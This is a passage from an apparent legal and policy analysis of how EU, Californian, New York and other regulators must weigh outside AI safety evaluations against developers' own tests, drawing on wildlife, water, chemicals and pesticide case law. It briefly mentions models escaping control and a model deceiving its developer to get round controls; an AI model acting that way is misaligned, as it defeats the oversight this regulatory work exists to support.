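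The whistleblower tool covers rules on AI models. An employee of a contracted evaluator might count as professionally connected to the developer, but the university group has no such connection.

The group can still write to the Commission. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles anyone who writes to an EU institution in a treaty language to an answer in that language. An acknowledgement would probably satisfy this duty, and the Commission does not have to discuss the grading of 40 laboratory transcripts. The duty of careful examination from *Technische Universität München* would matter more if the Commission were already taking a decision about the model, but a letter alone doesn't oblige it to take one.

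### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to it, most of them academics. Their tasks include warning the office about systemic risks. In October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which models had escaped control.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts, and it may include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The article doesn't limit the panel to official tests, so an alert is the most promising route for the university's paper.

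The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Any member of the panel may start preparing an alert, so the university group first needs to interest one expert. If at least three members ask, the chair may have a hearing organised to gather evidence from outsiders, and the Commission must publish the participants and conclusions. At the hearing, the group could explain its prompts and the developer could explain why its own staff had found nothing.

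If the panel also wants the records behind the developer's 200 attempts, the member leading the task can ask the AI Office to obtain them from the developer, provided at least a third of the panel agrees. The office judges whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must normally deal with it within two weeks. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.

The panel can issue the alert by a simple majority of all its members, or 31 votes out of 60. The AI Office then "shall evaluate" the alert and decide whether to use its powers, normally within two weeks of receiving everything it needs. That is too short to repeat a serious laboratory evaluation, but it may be long enough for the office to decide whether to demand records or begin a test, which is all it has to decide at that stage.

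The alert creates the strongest duty to consider evidence about general-purpose models, but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after one. If it decides not to, the AI Office closes the alert. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, but does not expressly require them when it closes an alert, which is odd because an alert is more serious. The university group, which supplied the evidence, has no formal role unless the panel invites it to a hearing.

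### What the Commission can do with a test

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. According to the penalty provisions reproduced by Eduverse, it can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer up to the same amount for refusing access for an evaluation.

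Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out what access the developer must give. This access can include the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would track its tests. Very few outside testers get access on these terms.

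With that access, the Commission could settle the disagreement between the two hypothetical tests. It could repeat the laboratory task on the version that customers use, trying the university's prompts and then harder ones. It would then rely mainly on its own result, and the university's paper would have served as a tip. Uuk wanted the regulation to state that evaluators can also test a model before the developer has added its safeguards. The final text instead promises access to all the elements needed for the evaluation, which arguably covers such tests.

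In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health or another public interest that the Act protects. An outside test may be the only evidence available that quickly. But the Commission also needs an initial (prima facie) finding that the developer has broken the Act. The 6 of 40 would support a claim that the model is dangerous. The Commission would still need evidence that the developer had failed in its duties, such as proof that its staff had given up after the first refusal.

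If the Commission opens proceedings and then decides not to fine the developer, it must close them by a decision. Downstream providers whose complaint started the proceedings may give their views first. Researchers and campaign groups have no such right, even if the Commission investigated because of their test. The Commission may reopen a case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's risks have changed significantly. A later outside test could give the Commission grounds to reopen a case, but the researchers could not require it to do so.

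The developer has detailed rights of defence. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file. The Commission needs these safeguards before it imposes a large fine, but they also let a skilled team criticise the university's grading at length in a document that the university has no right to see or answer.

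Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for such proceedings agrees that the developer's side may see them. This can be a problem for safety testers, whose paper may contain the prompts that produced the dangerous answers. A developer that learned the prompts could block them, which would be good for the public but might leave the underlying ability intact, and a repeat of the test would then find nothing. The testers can mark parts of their paper as confidential, and in exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold documents even from the developer's outside experts.

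Uuk had proposed a formal way for independent researchers, civil society organisations and affected downstream companies to submit evidence or observations during enforcement proceedings. He argued that this would improve the Commission's decisions and make them more legitimate. The regulation adopted three months later does not include one, nor does it require the Commission to publish a summary of its evaluation findings, which he had also requested.

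His precedent was EU competition law, which lets interested third parties submit observations. That rule is narrower than his proposal because it gives outsiders a right to be heard only if they show a "sufficient interest". A company that has lost customers to a cartel can usually show one, but a university laboratory might find it harder. His proposal would have let researchers take part because of their expertise, even if they had nothing at stake.

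Researchers can still send evidence, and the July regulation has a rule for documents that people supply voluntarily. Documents must normally arrive electronically with a qualified electronic signature, a certified digital equivalent of a handwritten one. The European Commission counts a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement, but the regulation sets no deadline for reading it. The Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a breach, and some steps in an investigation restart that period, so it can leave a document unread for a long time without losing its power to impose a fine.

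### Tests that developers agree to accept

Some of the outside evidence the AI Office receives comes through developers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the rules for such models. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any models that carry systemic risk, in addition to doing their own testing. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe, and developers that have searched properly and found no suitable evaluator.

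Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model, including any available reports from outside evaluators. The office therefore routinely receives some third-party evaluations. But the developer chooses the evaluators, so the arrangement does little to help groups the developer would not have invited.

The code is more useful to uninvited testers after a model's release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models and to publish the criteria for choosing those evaluators. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and publish their findings. Evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This addresses the legal risk that the California report wanted to remove through safe harbours, but only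 for evaluators whom signatories accept.

None of this requires the regulator to consider or act on an outside evaluation. The Commission must consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine, so a developer's treatment of outside evaluators could affect the amount.

### Mandatory and optional review in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a report with each new model they release. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. They do not have to involve any, and the state does not have to consider evaluations done by others.

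The law also sets up a system for reporting "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must normally report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and members of the public can report incidents too. The office "shall review" developers' reports and "may review" those from the public. Because both phrases appear in the same sentence, a court would find it very hard to conclude that legislators meant the same thing by them. California chose to require review of developers' reports but not of reports from outsiders.

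The university's paper might not even qualify for optional review. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers, among other things, actual harm from a catastrophic risk and injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to produce it. A controlled experiment in which a model gives dangerous advice and nobody uses it does not fit easily into any of these categories. The group could send the paper anyway, or send it to the state's Attorney General, who alone can seek penalties under the law and would be free to use the paper or ignore it.

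From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. Reports from the public that the office did not review would not appear there, so outsiders could not easily tell how many it had set aside.

### Other American rules and proposals

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The office will regularly receive information from them through these reports, but outsiders who want it to consider contrary test results will mostly depend on its willingness to do so.

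At the federal level, the voluntary safety pact of September 2026 cannot give a university a legal right to have an agency read its work. An agency that proposed a binding rule on AI models would still have to answer significant comments.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys proposals from the states, Congress, the executive branch and industry. It argues that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise, but warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that measure what their designers intend. A law requiring developers to hire an assessor would improve the evidence regulators receive, but it would not settle what they must do with an evaluation that nobody commissioned. A regulator might even feel safer ignoring such an evaluation if the hired assessor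 had found no problem.

An American agency can use an outside test without an AI-specific law. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The agency's complaint cited independent testing that found the software was 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose text. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. The case concerned misleading advertising, where a measured accuracy can directly contradict an advertised figure. Safety tests are harder to use in this way because a developer's statement that a model gives "no meaningful help" with a task depends on what counts as help.

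### Britain's sector regulators

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, so no British law deals specifically with third-party evaluations of general-purpose models. A sector regulator that receives one must apply its own legislation and the general duties to make reasonable inquiries and take relevant considerations into account, which come from *Tameside* and the Heathrow case. Whether a regulator must consider an evaluation therefore depends largely on whether the evaluation concerns a product that some regulator already supervises.

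A test of AI software that reads medical scans would go to the medicines and medical devices regulator, which already has reason to care whether the software misses tumours. Ofcom, the communications regulator, may handle cases where a chatbot on a social network produces harmful images, and has investigated X over its chatbot Grok. Under the Online Safety Act, approved organisations can also bring "super-complaints" to Ofcom about widespread problems.

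The laboratory paper has no such obvious recipient. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to understand it, but could only ask the developer about it. The bodies with legal powers over dangerous chemicals mostly regulate the people who make, store or use them. One of these bodies might agree that the model is dangerous but have no power over the company that released it.

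## Duties to use the best available evidence in other fields

Regulators of wildlife, drinking water, chemicals and pesticides work under laws that contain much more about evidence than the AI statutes do. Several require the regulator to use the best available evidence, so it may not disregard existing evidence that is better than the evidence it relies on. If a regulator only had to consider the evidence, it could lawfully choose the developer's test over the university's even if most specialists thought the university's was better. That choice would be unlawful if the law required the best available evidence and the university could prove that its test was better.

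A breach of the duty to use the best available evidence is hard to prove because judges seldom rank scientific studies. They are more willing to decide what "available" means and whether a regulator has ignored evidence.

### Tortoises and goshawks

The US Endangered Species Act requires the Secretary of the Interior to decide whether a species is endangered "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available to him". Once he lists a species, the Act generally forbids people to harm or capture it, which can stop building work, so both developers and conservation groups have reasons to send him evidence he did not commission.

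In May 1989 several environmental groups asked the Fish and Wildlife Service, which handles listings for the Secretary of the Interior, to protect the desert tortoise. They cited a fatal and apparently contagious respiratory disease in wild tortoises, mostly in California. That August the Secretary issued an emergency listing for the tortoises of the Mojave Desert, including those in Nevada. Las Vegas, the state of Nevada and some property developers sued, partly because the evidence that the disease had reached Nevada was poor.

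In *City of Las Vegas v. Lujan* (1989), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, refused to suspend the emergency listing of the desert tortoise under the Endangered Species Act. It held that the Act merely forbids the Secretary of the Interior to disregard evidence "that is in some way better than the evidence he relies on". If the available data are inconclusive, he must still rely on them. Nobody had alleged that he ignored anything better, and the court saw no need for him to wait until the disease threatening the tortoises crossed the state line. The court adopted this reading only for emergency listings, which lapse after 240 days unless the Secretary completes the ordinary procedure.

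Eleven years later the same court applied the rule to an ordinary listing decision. The Southwest Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, had petitioned the Service in 1994 to protect the Queen Charlotte goshawk, a rarely seen hawk. The Service refused, lost in court because it had relied on what another agency might do for the bird in the future, and refused again. The trial judge found the population estimates too weak to support either side and ordered the Service to count the goshawks.

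In *Southwest Center for Biological Diversity v. Babbitt* (2000), the D.C. Circuit overturned that order. It held that the Secretary "has no obligation to conduct independent studies", because the Act requires him to decide on the data he has. The campaign group had argued that the existing estimates already showed a bird close to extinction, and had not asked for a count. The court sent the case back so that the trial judge could rule on the group's argument.

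An AI regulator under this rule would not have to repeat the university's test, but it also could not cite the weakness of both tests to put off its decision indefinitely. That limit on delay depends on the Act's petition process, which has little to do with evidence. Anyone may petition for a listing, and the Service then normally has 90 days to say whether the petition deserves a full review and 12 months to decide. The environmental groups submitted their information about the tortoises as a petition, so the Service had to answer it.

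In 2017 a federal trial court quoted the goshawk ruling outside wildlife law, against cosmetology schools that were challenging the Education Department.

### A goal of zero for chloroform

Chlorine kills germs in drinking water but leaves traces of chloroform, and rodents given large doses of chloroform developed tumours. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set a goal for each contaminant at a level that has no known or expected effect on health and allows a margin of safety. The agency then sets an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible. When it bases a decision on science, it must use "the best available, peer-reviewed science".

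When the EPA lacks good data on low doses of a carcinogen, it assumes that risk is proportional to dose, so that no amount is safe. In 1994 it proposed a goal of zero for chloroform on that assumption. An expert panel convened under its auspices later found that chloroform causes cancer by damaging cells, which then multiply to repair the damage, so a dose too small to damage cells would cause no tumours. In March 1998 the agency publicly agreed. It calculated that 600 parts per billion would be safe with respect to cancer, with a thousandfold margin. It proposed a goal of 300 because smaller doses could harm the liver, but in December it adopted a goal of zero.

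Manufacturers' associations sued, and in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A.* (2000) the D.C. Circuit struck the goal down. The EPA had argued that it wanted to hear first from its Science Advisory Board, which would not report until after the legal deadline for the rule. The court replied that new findings might always contradict the old ones, and that "available" would be a senseless word if it meant "expected to be available at some future date". The agency also said that it was reconsidering how much of people's exposure to chloroform came from water, which could bring the safe level down to 70 parts per billion. The judges accepted that this might justify choosing 70, but not a figure outside the range. They also rejected the argument that the goal was only "interim", because the Act covers any action the agency takes.

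EPA's *Water supply* notice then removed the zero goal, and in 2006 the agency set one of 70 parts per billion.

The challengers had an unusually easy case to prove because the EPA itself had written that the science for a safe threshold was "well founded", so the judges did not have to choose between scientists. The agency had made no such admission in a later case about limits on radioactive substances in water, where challengers told the D.C. Circuit (2003) that it had not used the best available science. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court rejected the argument that the EPA's method was out of date, because the agency had followed the most recent federal guidance on radiation.

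The chloroform case also shows that the standard does not inherently favor caution. The chemical companies that won feared that a zero goal would raise the cost of cleaning up polluted sites, and the better evidence showed that their product was less dangerous than the regulator had assumed. If AI law contained the same rule, developers would use it too. A regulator that restricted a model on a worst-case assumption would be open to legal challenge if it had already accepted better evidence that the model was safe.

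### Information a regulator could reasonably get

In 2016, Congress added three related duties to section 26 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals. They apply when the EPA orders tests, reviews new chemicals or decides whether existing ones are too dangerous.

When the agency bases a decision on science, it must use information and methods in a way consistent with the "best available science". The Act lists factors for it to consider, including whether the information suits the purpose, how clearly the data and assumptions are documented, how uncertainty was handled, and how far the information has been independently verified. The agency must also base its decision on the "weight of the scientific evidence", so it cannot rely on one study without considering the rest. It must also take into account information that is "reasonably available" to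 it.

The phrase "reasonably available information" could matter most to outside testers. In a 2017 rule on how it assesses the risks of existing chemicals, the EPA defined the phrase to include information it already has and information it can reasonably "generate, obtain, and synthesize" within its deadlines. The goshawk ruling allowed a regulator to rely on the evidence it already had, but the chemicals rule requires the EPA to consider whether it could get better evidence in time. The EPA can also demand data from companies and order them to run tests, so information in a manufacturer's files may count as available even if the manufacturer does not want to share it.

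The Act also lets anyone petition the agency to start making a rule about a chemical. The EPA has 90 days to respond and must publish its reasons if it refuses. The petitioner can then go to court, as campaigners did over fluoride in drinking water. A researcher who sends a study with a petition therefore has a right to a reasoned answer, unlike one who only emails the study.

### Pesticide makers' own studies

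In September 2016, a group of activists went into shops in the Ariège, in south-western France, and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate. Prosecutors charged 21 people, who pleaded necessity, arguing that they had been trying to protect public health because the EU's approval system could not be trusted. They complained, among other things, that pesticide makers supply the safety studies for their own products and that the law does not require independent studies to check them. The French court asked the EU's highest court whether the pesticide regulation was valid.

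The case, usually called *Blaise* after the first defendant, is the most direct ruling by a high court on how a regulator should treat outside evidence that contradicts a company's. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2019) upheld the regulation and explained what it requires of the authorities. Because their assessment must be independent and objective, they are "of necessity bound to take into account relevant evidence" that might contradict the applicant's studies. They must use the most reliable data available and the latest international research, and must not give the applicant's studies more weight in every case.

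The court put the burden of proof on the company applying for approval. It did not rank outside studies above the company's or say how much weight either should receive. An authority may not rely on a study unless the company shows that a reliable institution carried it out using accepted methods. If the company's evidence falls short, the authority must ask for more, and if the company still has not proved its case, the authority must refuse approval without having to carry out a second assessment of its own. A contrary study can therefore lead to refusal by leaving the company's proof incomplete, even if it does not prove that the pesticide is dangerous.

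The regulation also requires applicants to include in their files the peer-reviewed studies of the substance's side effects published in the previous ten years, including unfavourable ones. The authorities thus receive many outside studies without third parties having to submit them, although the duty does not cover studies that have not been peer reviewed.

The activists lost on the point they cared about most, because the court found nothing invalid in a system that does not routinely require an independent counter-analysis. It noted that authorities can consult experts and reopen an approval at any time. It declined to judge how the authorities had handled glyphosate, because a mistake in one procedure would not make the general rules unlawful. The ruling governs how officials treat contrary studies, but it does not ensure that anyone will pay for them.

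An earlier EU case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), concerned expert advice that the regulator had requested. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. The relevant scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban and lost in 2002. The Court of First Instance held that EU institutions may depart from an expert committee's opinion, but must give specific reasons of at least the same scientific level. This rule does not cover an outside study submitted on its own. If a scientific committee adopts the study's conclusion, though, the institution must give reasons of that level to reject it.

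### Eight hundred proposals to test on animals

REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, 2006), comes closest of these laws to an explicit duty to consider evidence the regulator did not commission. Companies must have permission before they run certain tests on animals. Under Article 40(2), the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) publishes each testing proposal involving vertebrates and invites anyone to send "scientifically valid information and studies" about the substance and the hazard in question within 45 days. All valid information it receives "shall be taken into account" when it prepares its decision. The aim is to avoid killing animals to learn something already known.

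*Experiences of the REACH Testing Proposals System to Reduce Animal Testing* (Taylor, Stengel and colleagues, 2014) covers the system's first three years. Between August 2009 and July 2012, ECHA published 817 proposals, which would have used more than 850,000 animals. Toxicologists employed by the European Coalition to End Animal Experiments, a campaign group, commented on 391 of the proposals. ECHA reported in 2012 that no information from third parties had yet given it grounds to reject a proposal itself.

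Three of the paper's four authors worked for the coalition, and they dispute this. They found at least six rejections among the published decisions, two of which credited the coalition's comments. Even on their count, outright rejections were very rare. They attribute this to ECHA's position that a company is responsible for its own safety file, so only the company could decide to rely on, for example, existing tests of a similar chemical. ECHA might therefore find an outsider's argument convincing and still approve the test.

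The agency therefore passed the comments to the company, together with a draft decision that usually approved the test and dismissed the comments. The company had 30 days to respond. ECHA was still forwarding comments this way in 2015, and by then it had held more than 470 further consultations.

The comments did have some effect on companies. By the end of 2012, companies had withdrawn their proposals for 145 substances, 42 per cent of closed cases. Most gave no public reason, so nobody knows how many withdrawals the coalition caused. The link is clear in one case, in which a company proposed to test a by-product of steelmaking on pregnant animals. The coalition replied that the by-product consisted of iron oxides and that doctors give iron to pregnant women. The company withdrew the proposal and confirmed that it had used the coalition's comments to justify not doing the test.

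For 16 of the 391 proposals, the coalition also found existing data on the substance itself that the company had not reported. That is only 4 per cent, but the companies had every opportunity to find these data first. The coalition had an obvious interest in stopping the tests, but it still provided useful facts that ECHA could check.

Practical details limited what outsiders could contribute. At first ECHA published little more than the name of the substance, the hazard and the deadline. The coalition asked for the full files under EU transparency law, but they often arrived after the 45 days had passed. ECHA also published 62 per cent of the substances in six months of 2011, which made it impossible to comment on them all. The agency answered point by point in its early replies, once in three and a half pages. Later it told the coalition that a suggested strategy for avoiding a test was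 not "information or studies".

The European Ombudsman investigated a complaint about ECHA's handling of animal tests. ECHA (2015) accepted the Ombudsman's proposed solution, and ECHA's *Considerations for alternative methods need to be included in your testing proposal* (2016) explained that companies now had to document that they had considered alternatives before proposing an animal test. This changed the companies' duties, but not how ECHA treated evidence from third parties. The wording of Article 40(2) is unchanged in the current text, reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Article 40*.

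### Evidence that does not count

A duty to use the best evidence extends only to what the law counts as evidence. ECHA could set aside the coalition's strategies because Article 40(2) covers only "scientifically valid information and studies". American law on medical devices has more detailed rules about which evidence counts.

The Food and Drug Administration must decide whether there is reasonable assurance that certain devices are safe and effective. Under 21 CFR 860.7, the manufacturer may submit any form of evidence, but the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence". This includes controlled trials, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on the market. It excludes isolated case reports, random experience, unsubstantiated opinions, and reports without enough detail to evaluate.

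The exclusion applies when someone tries to show that a device is safe or effective. The same regulation allows the agency to consider the excluded material when identifying devices whose safety or effectiveness is questionable. This difference seems sensible, because three screenshots of a chatbot explaining how to make a poison can't show how often it does so, but they might well be enough to make an official look into it.

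This rule already applies to some AI products. The FDA regulates scan-reading software as a medical device, so a hospital that tests the software on its own patients and carefully documents its method can produce valid scientific evidence about it. A doctor's letter reporting that the software "seems to miss things" would not qualify, though it could still prompt questions.

Filters like these spare regulators from analysing everything they receive and make it harder for a competitor to block a product with a flimsy report. They can also favour companies, which have the money to run studies in the approved form. ECHA treated the coalition's computer predictions as useful only after the coalition learned to submit them on the agency's reporting templates, with evidence that each model was valid for the substance in question. University researchers who evaluate an AI model have no equivalent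 template.

### The agency's own experts

Even when evidence qualifies, American courts usually let the agency decide what it shows. The leading case, *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), concerned a partly built dam on Elk Creek in Oregon. After the US Army Corps of Engineers published its environmental assessment, two new documents appeared: an internal memorandum by state biologists suggesting that the dam would harm fish more than the Corps had predicted, and a federal soil survey. The Corps decided that neither required a new assessment.

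The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that decision. It held that an agency must take a "hard look" at significant new information, even after its main study is complete, if it still has a major decision to make. But when specialists disagree, the agency may rely on "the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts", even if a judge finds the other side more persuasive. In this case, the Corps had gone beyond its own staff and hired two independent experts, who found serious faults in the study behind the biologists' memorandum.

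An AI regulator would be following the Corps' example if it sent the university's paper to two outside specialists and published their criticisms. A regulator whose staff lacked expertise in laboratory biology would have a weaker claim to deference, because *Marsh* protects the opinions of qualified experts.

The Supreme Court went further in 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil, after an environmental assessment of some 3,600 pages. Opponents argued that the board should have said more about the drilling and refining the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part ruled for the board. The majority told judges to give substantial deference to an agency's choices about the depth and breadth of its study. Like *Marsh*, the case arose under a law on how agencies study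 environmental effects, which contains no duty to use the best available science. Agencies will probably still cite the decision when accused of giving too little space to a contrary study.

Courts show similar restraint in species cases. When a coalition challenged a listing, the 11th Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated the usual rule that judges may not substitute their judgement for the agency's. Brandon (2015) argues that courts have taken this deference too far under section 7 of the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that their projects do not threaten listed species. He thinks judges in those cases should defer less to the agencies' science and more often admit scientific evidence from outside the record, meaning the documents the agency had before it.

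American judges normally review a regulator's decision on the record alone, so a study that arrives after the decision may never reach them. An outside tester, such as a university, should therefore send its paper before the regulator decides and keep proof that it arrived.

### The university's paper under three laws

Suppose a regulator has the developer's result of 0 of 200 and the university's result of 6 of 40, and must decide whether the model may stay on the market. It would handle the two tests differently under the wildlife, chemicals and pesticide laws.

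Under the wildlife standard, the regulator compares the tests and decides on the evidence it has. It could not leave the paper out if the paper was the better evidence. The university would argue that its testers had tried harder, and the developer would point to its five times larger sample. If the regulator's specialists gave a sensible reason for preferring the developer's test, a court would very probably accept it. The university's chances would be much better if an internal memo showed those same specialists calling its method superior, because the regulator would then be in much the same position as the EPA was over chloroform.

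Under the chemicals law the regulator would have to weigh the two tests together. It might give the university's test more weight because the university described its method in a paper, whereas a system card may only summarise the result. The regulator would also have to ask what other evidence was reasonably available. It could demand the transcripts of the 200 attempts, which might explain the whole difference between the results within a few days, for example by showing that the developer's staff had given up after the first refusal. The regulator's decision could be challenged if it didn't ask for them. It might conclude that the model refuses casual users but helps persistent ones, which neither test had established alone.

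The pesticide law would be hardest on the developer, which would have to prove that its product is safe. The regulator would have to consider the university's paper because it might contradict the developer's test, and would have to ask the developer for more information if the evidence was insufficient. If the developer could not explain the 6 usable answers, the regulator would have to refuse approval, even if it thought the university's test was weaker than the developer's. A poor test would have less effect, because the regulator's duty is to consider relevant evidence and rely on the most reliable data. Still, a competitor would only have to raise a reasonable doubt, which is easier than running the better test.

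In the original example, the paper appears some weeks after release, when the regulator may already have made its decision. Under the wildlife law, the university could petition for a new decision, which would start the deadlines. It could also petition under the chemicals law and would receive an answer within 90 days. Under the pesticide regulation, the Commission may review an approval whenever new knowledge appears, and it must take account of a member state's request for a review. The regulation does not give a university the same standing, so the researchers would first have to convince a national government to make the request.

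### What AI regulators can borrow

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no general requirement that regulators use the best available evidence about a model. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, but this standard applies to the developer's tests, not to the evidence the regulator considers. Without such a requirement in statute, an American court could not hold an AI agency to the best-evidence duty from the chloroform case, and would fall back on the ordinary requirement that an agency explain its decisions.

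The position in the EU is less clear. *Blaise* relies partly on the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before a risk is certain. The court said that the principle also applies to EU policies on public health and the internal market, and that applying it properly requires an assessment "based on the most reliable scientific data available". If the Commission restricted a model to protect health, or examined whether to do so, a lawyer could argue that it had to consider contrary tests as carefully as pesticide authorities must. The argument has a gap, because the pesticide authorities' duty also comes from their obligation to assess every application independently, and nobody applies to the AI Office for approval of a model.

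The main obstacle to copying best-evidence laws from other fields is that they apply to a decision the regulator must make, such as listing a species, setting a water standard, judging the risk of a chemical or approving a pesticide. The university would gain more from a right to petition, with a deadline for the regulator to respond and publish its reasons, than from the words "best available" alone.

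The word "best" would also be harder to apply to AI evaluations. Toxicologists have standard test protocols and laboratory rules, so they can often agree that one study is better than another, though they may still disagree for years about a chemical such as chloroform. AI evaluators do not yet agree on how hard a tester should push a model or who should grade the answers. Judges comparing evaluations would probably defer to the regulator, so the rule would apply to little beyond evidence that the regulator had ignored or already admitted was better.

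AI test results also go out of date faster than chemical ones. Chloroform is the same substance in every study, but a developer can update a model several times in the period ECHA allows for a single consultation. A rule modelled on REACH, under which evidence must address "the relevant substance", might let a developer dismiss the university's paper because it tested last month's version. A drafter could prevent this by including a presumption that a result still holds for an updated model until the developer shows otherwise.

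## What makes an evaluator independent

A regulator that cannot easily rank two AI evaluations by their methods may prefer the one from the more independent evaluator. But "independent" can refer to who paid for the evaluation, who gave the evaluator access to the model, who chose what to test, or who gains from the result. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

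### Money, access, questions and gains

An evaluator who works for a developer usually wants to be hired again. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list some less obvious financial ties, such as bonuses linked to the developer's performance and the prospect of a job there. Testers who used to work for an AI company may also still hold shares in it that they can't yet sell. Koivula and Tlaie's main cautionary example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud.

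Developers can also influence evaluators by controlling access. Even METR, which developers don't pay, can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and a developer that disliked one report could offer less testing time for the next. An evaluator that knows this may soften its conclusions without anyone asking.

The choice of question matters because an honest answer to a narrow question can mislead. Suppose a developer hires an excellent laboratory to test whether its model helps people make toxic agents when they ask in English, and the laboratory accurately reports that it found no usable help. If the model does help people who ask in Portuguese, anyone who takes the report as general reassurance will be wrong.

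Evaluators may also gain from a particular result, as competitors do. A campaign group that raises money by warning about AI can make better use of an alarming result than a reassuring one. Even an unfunded academic has a mild interest in the outcome, because a paper that contradicts a system card is probably easier to publish than one that confirms it.

| Evaluator | Who paid? | Who granted access? | Who chose the question? | Who gains? |
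|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluator | The developer or a foundation | The developer | Usually both, by agreement | The evaluator, if a satisfied developer invites it back |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Usually the developer, voluntarily | The institute, within its government's priorities | The government, if it wants its own industry to look good |
| Unfunded academic | Nobody, apart from the university | Nobody, because the academic uses the public version | The academic | The academic, from a striking result |
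| Campaign group | Donors | Usually nobody | The group | The group, from an alarming result |
| Competitor | The competitor | Nobody, unless the developer agrees | The competitor | The competitor, from the developer's failure |

The unfunded academic does best in this table, largely because the academic has received no money or special access, such as a version of the model without safeguards. Contracted evaluators have more access, but often not much more. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations of the most advanced models have not included access to developers' live internal systems.

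### Who pays for the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in the system cards of several developers, and some received money from a developer they were helping to evaluate. Most of the funding came from a small group of foundations, companies and governments, and it was more concentrated than chance alone would explain.

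Concentrated funding affects how a regulator should interpret agreement between evaluators, even though it doesn't show that any result was wrong. If three groups that depend on one foundation all report that a model is safe, they may have looked for the same dangers because the foundation cared about them.

The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses undisclosed payments. It also starts from documents that developers write, and a developer has little reason to cite a university paper that contradicts its system card. The 68 per cent figure therefore applies only to the evidence that developers present, and uncommissioned evaluations might make up a much larger share of all the evidence.

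Outsiders seem to supply more of the evidence than developers do on some subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 release reports by developers with 248 third-party sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial.

Evaluators' disclosures show that financial ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its larger engagements. It also lists technical consultations in 2026 for the EU's AI Office, which supervises both companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts only a few specialised private evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, alongside a few government agencies. A regulator that refused to deal with anyone who had worked for a developer might struggle to find help.

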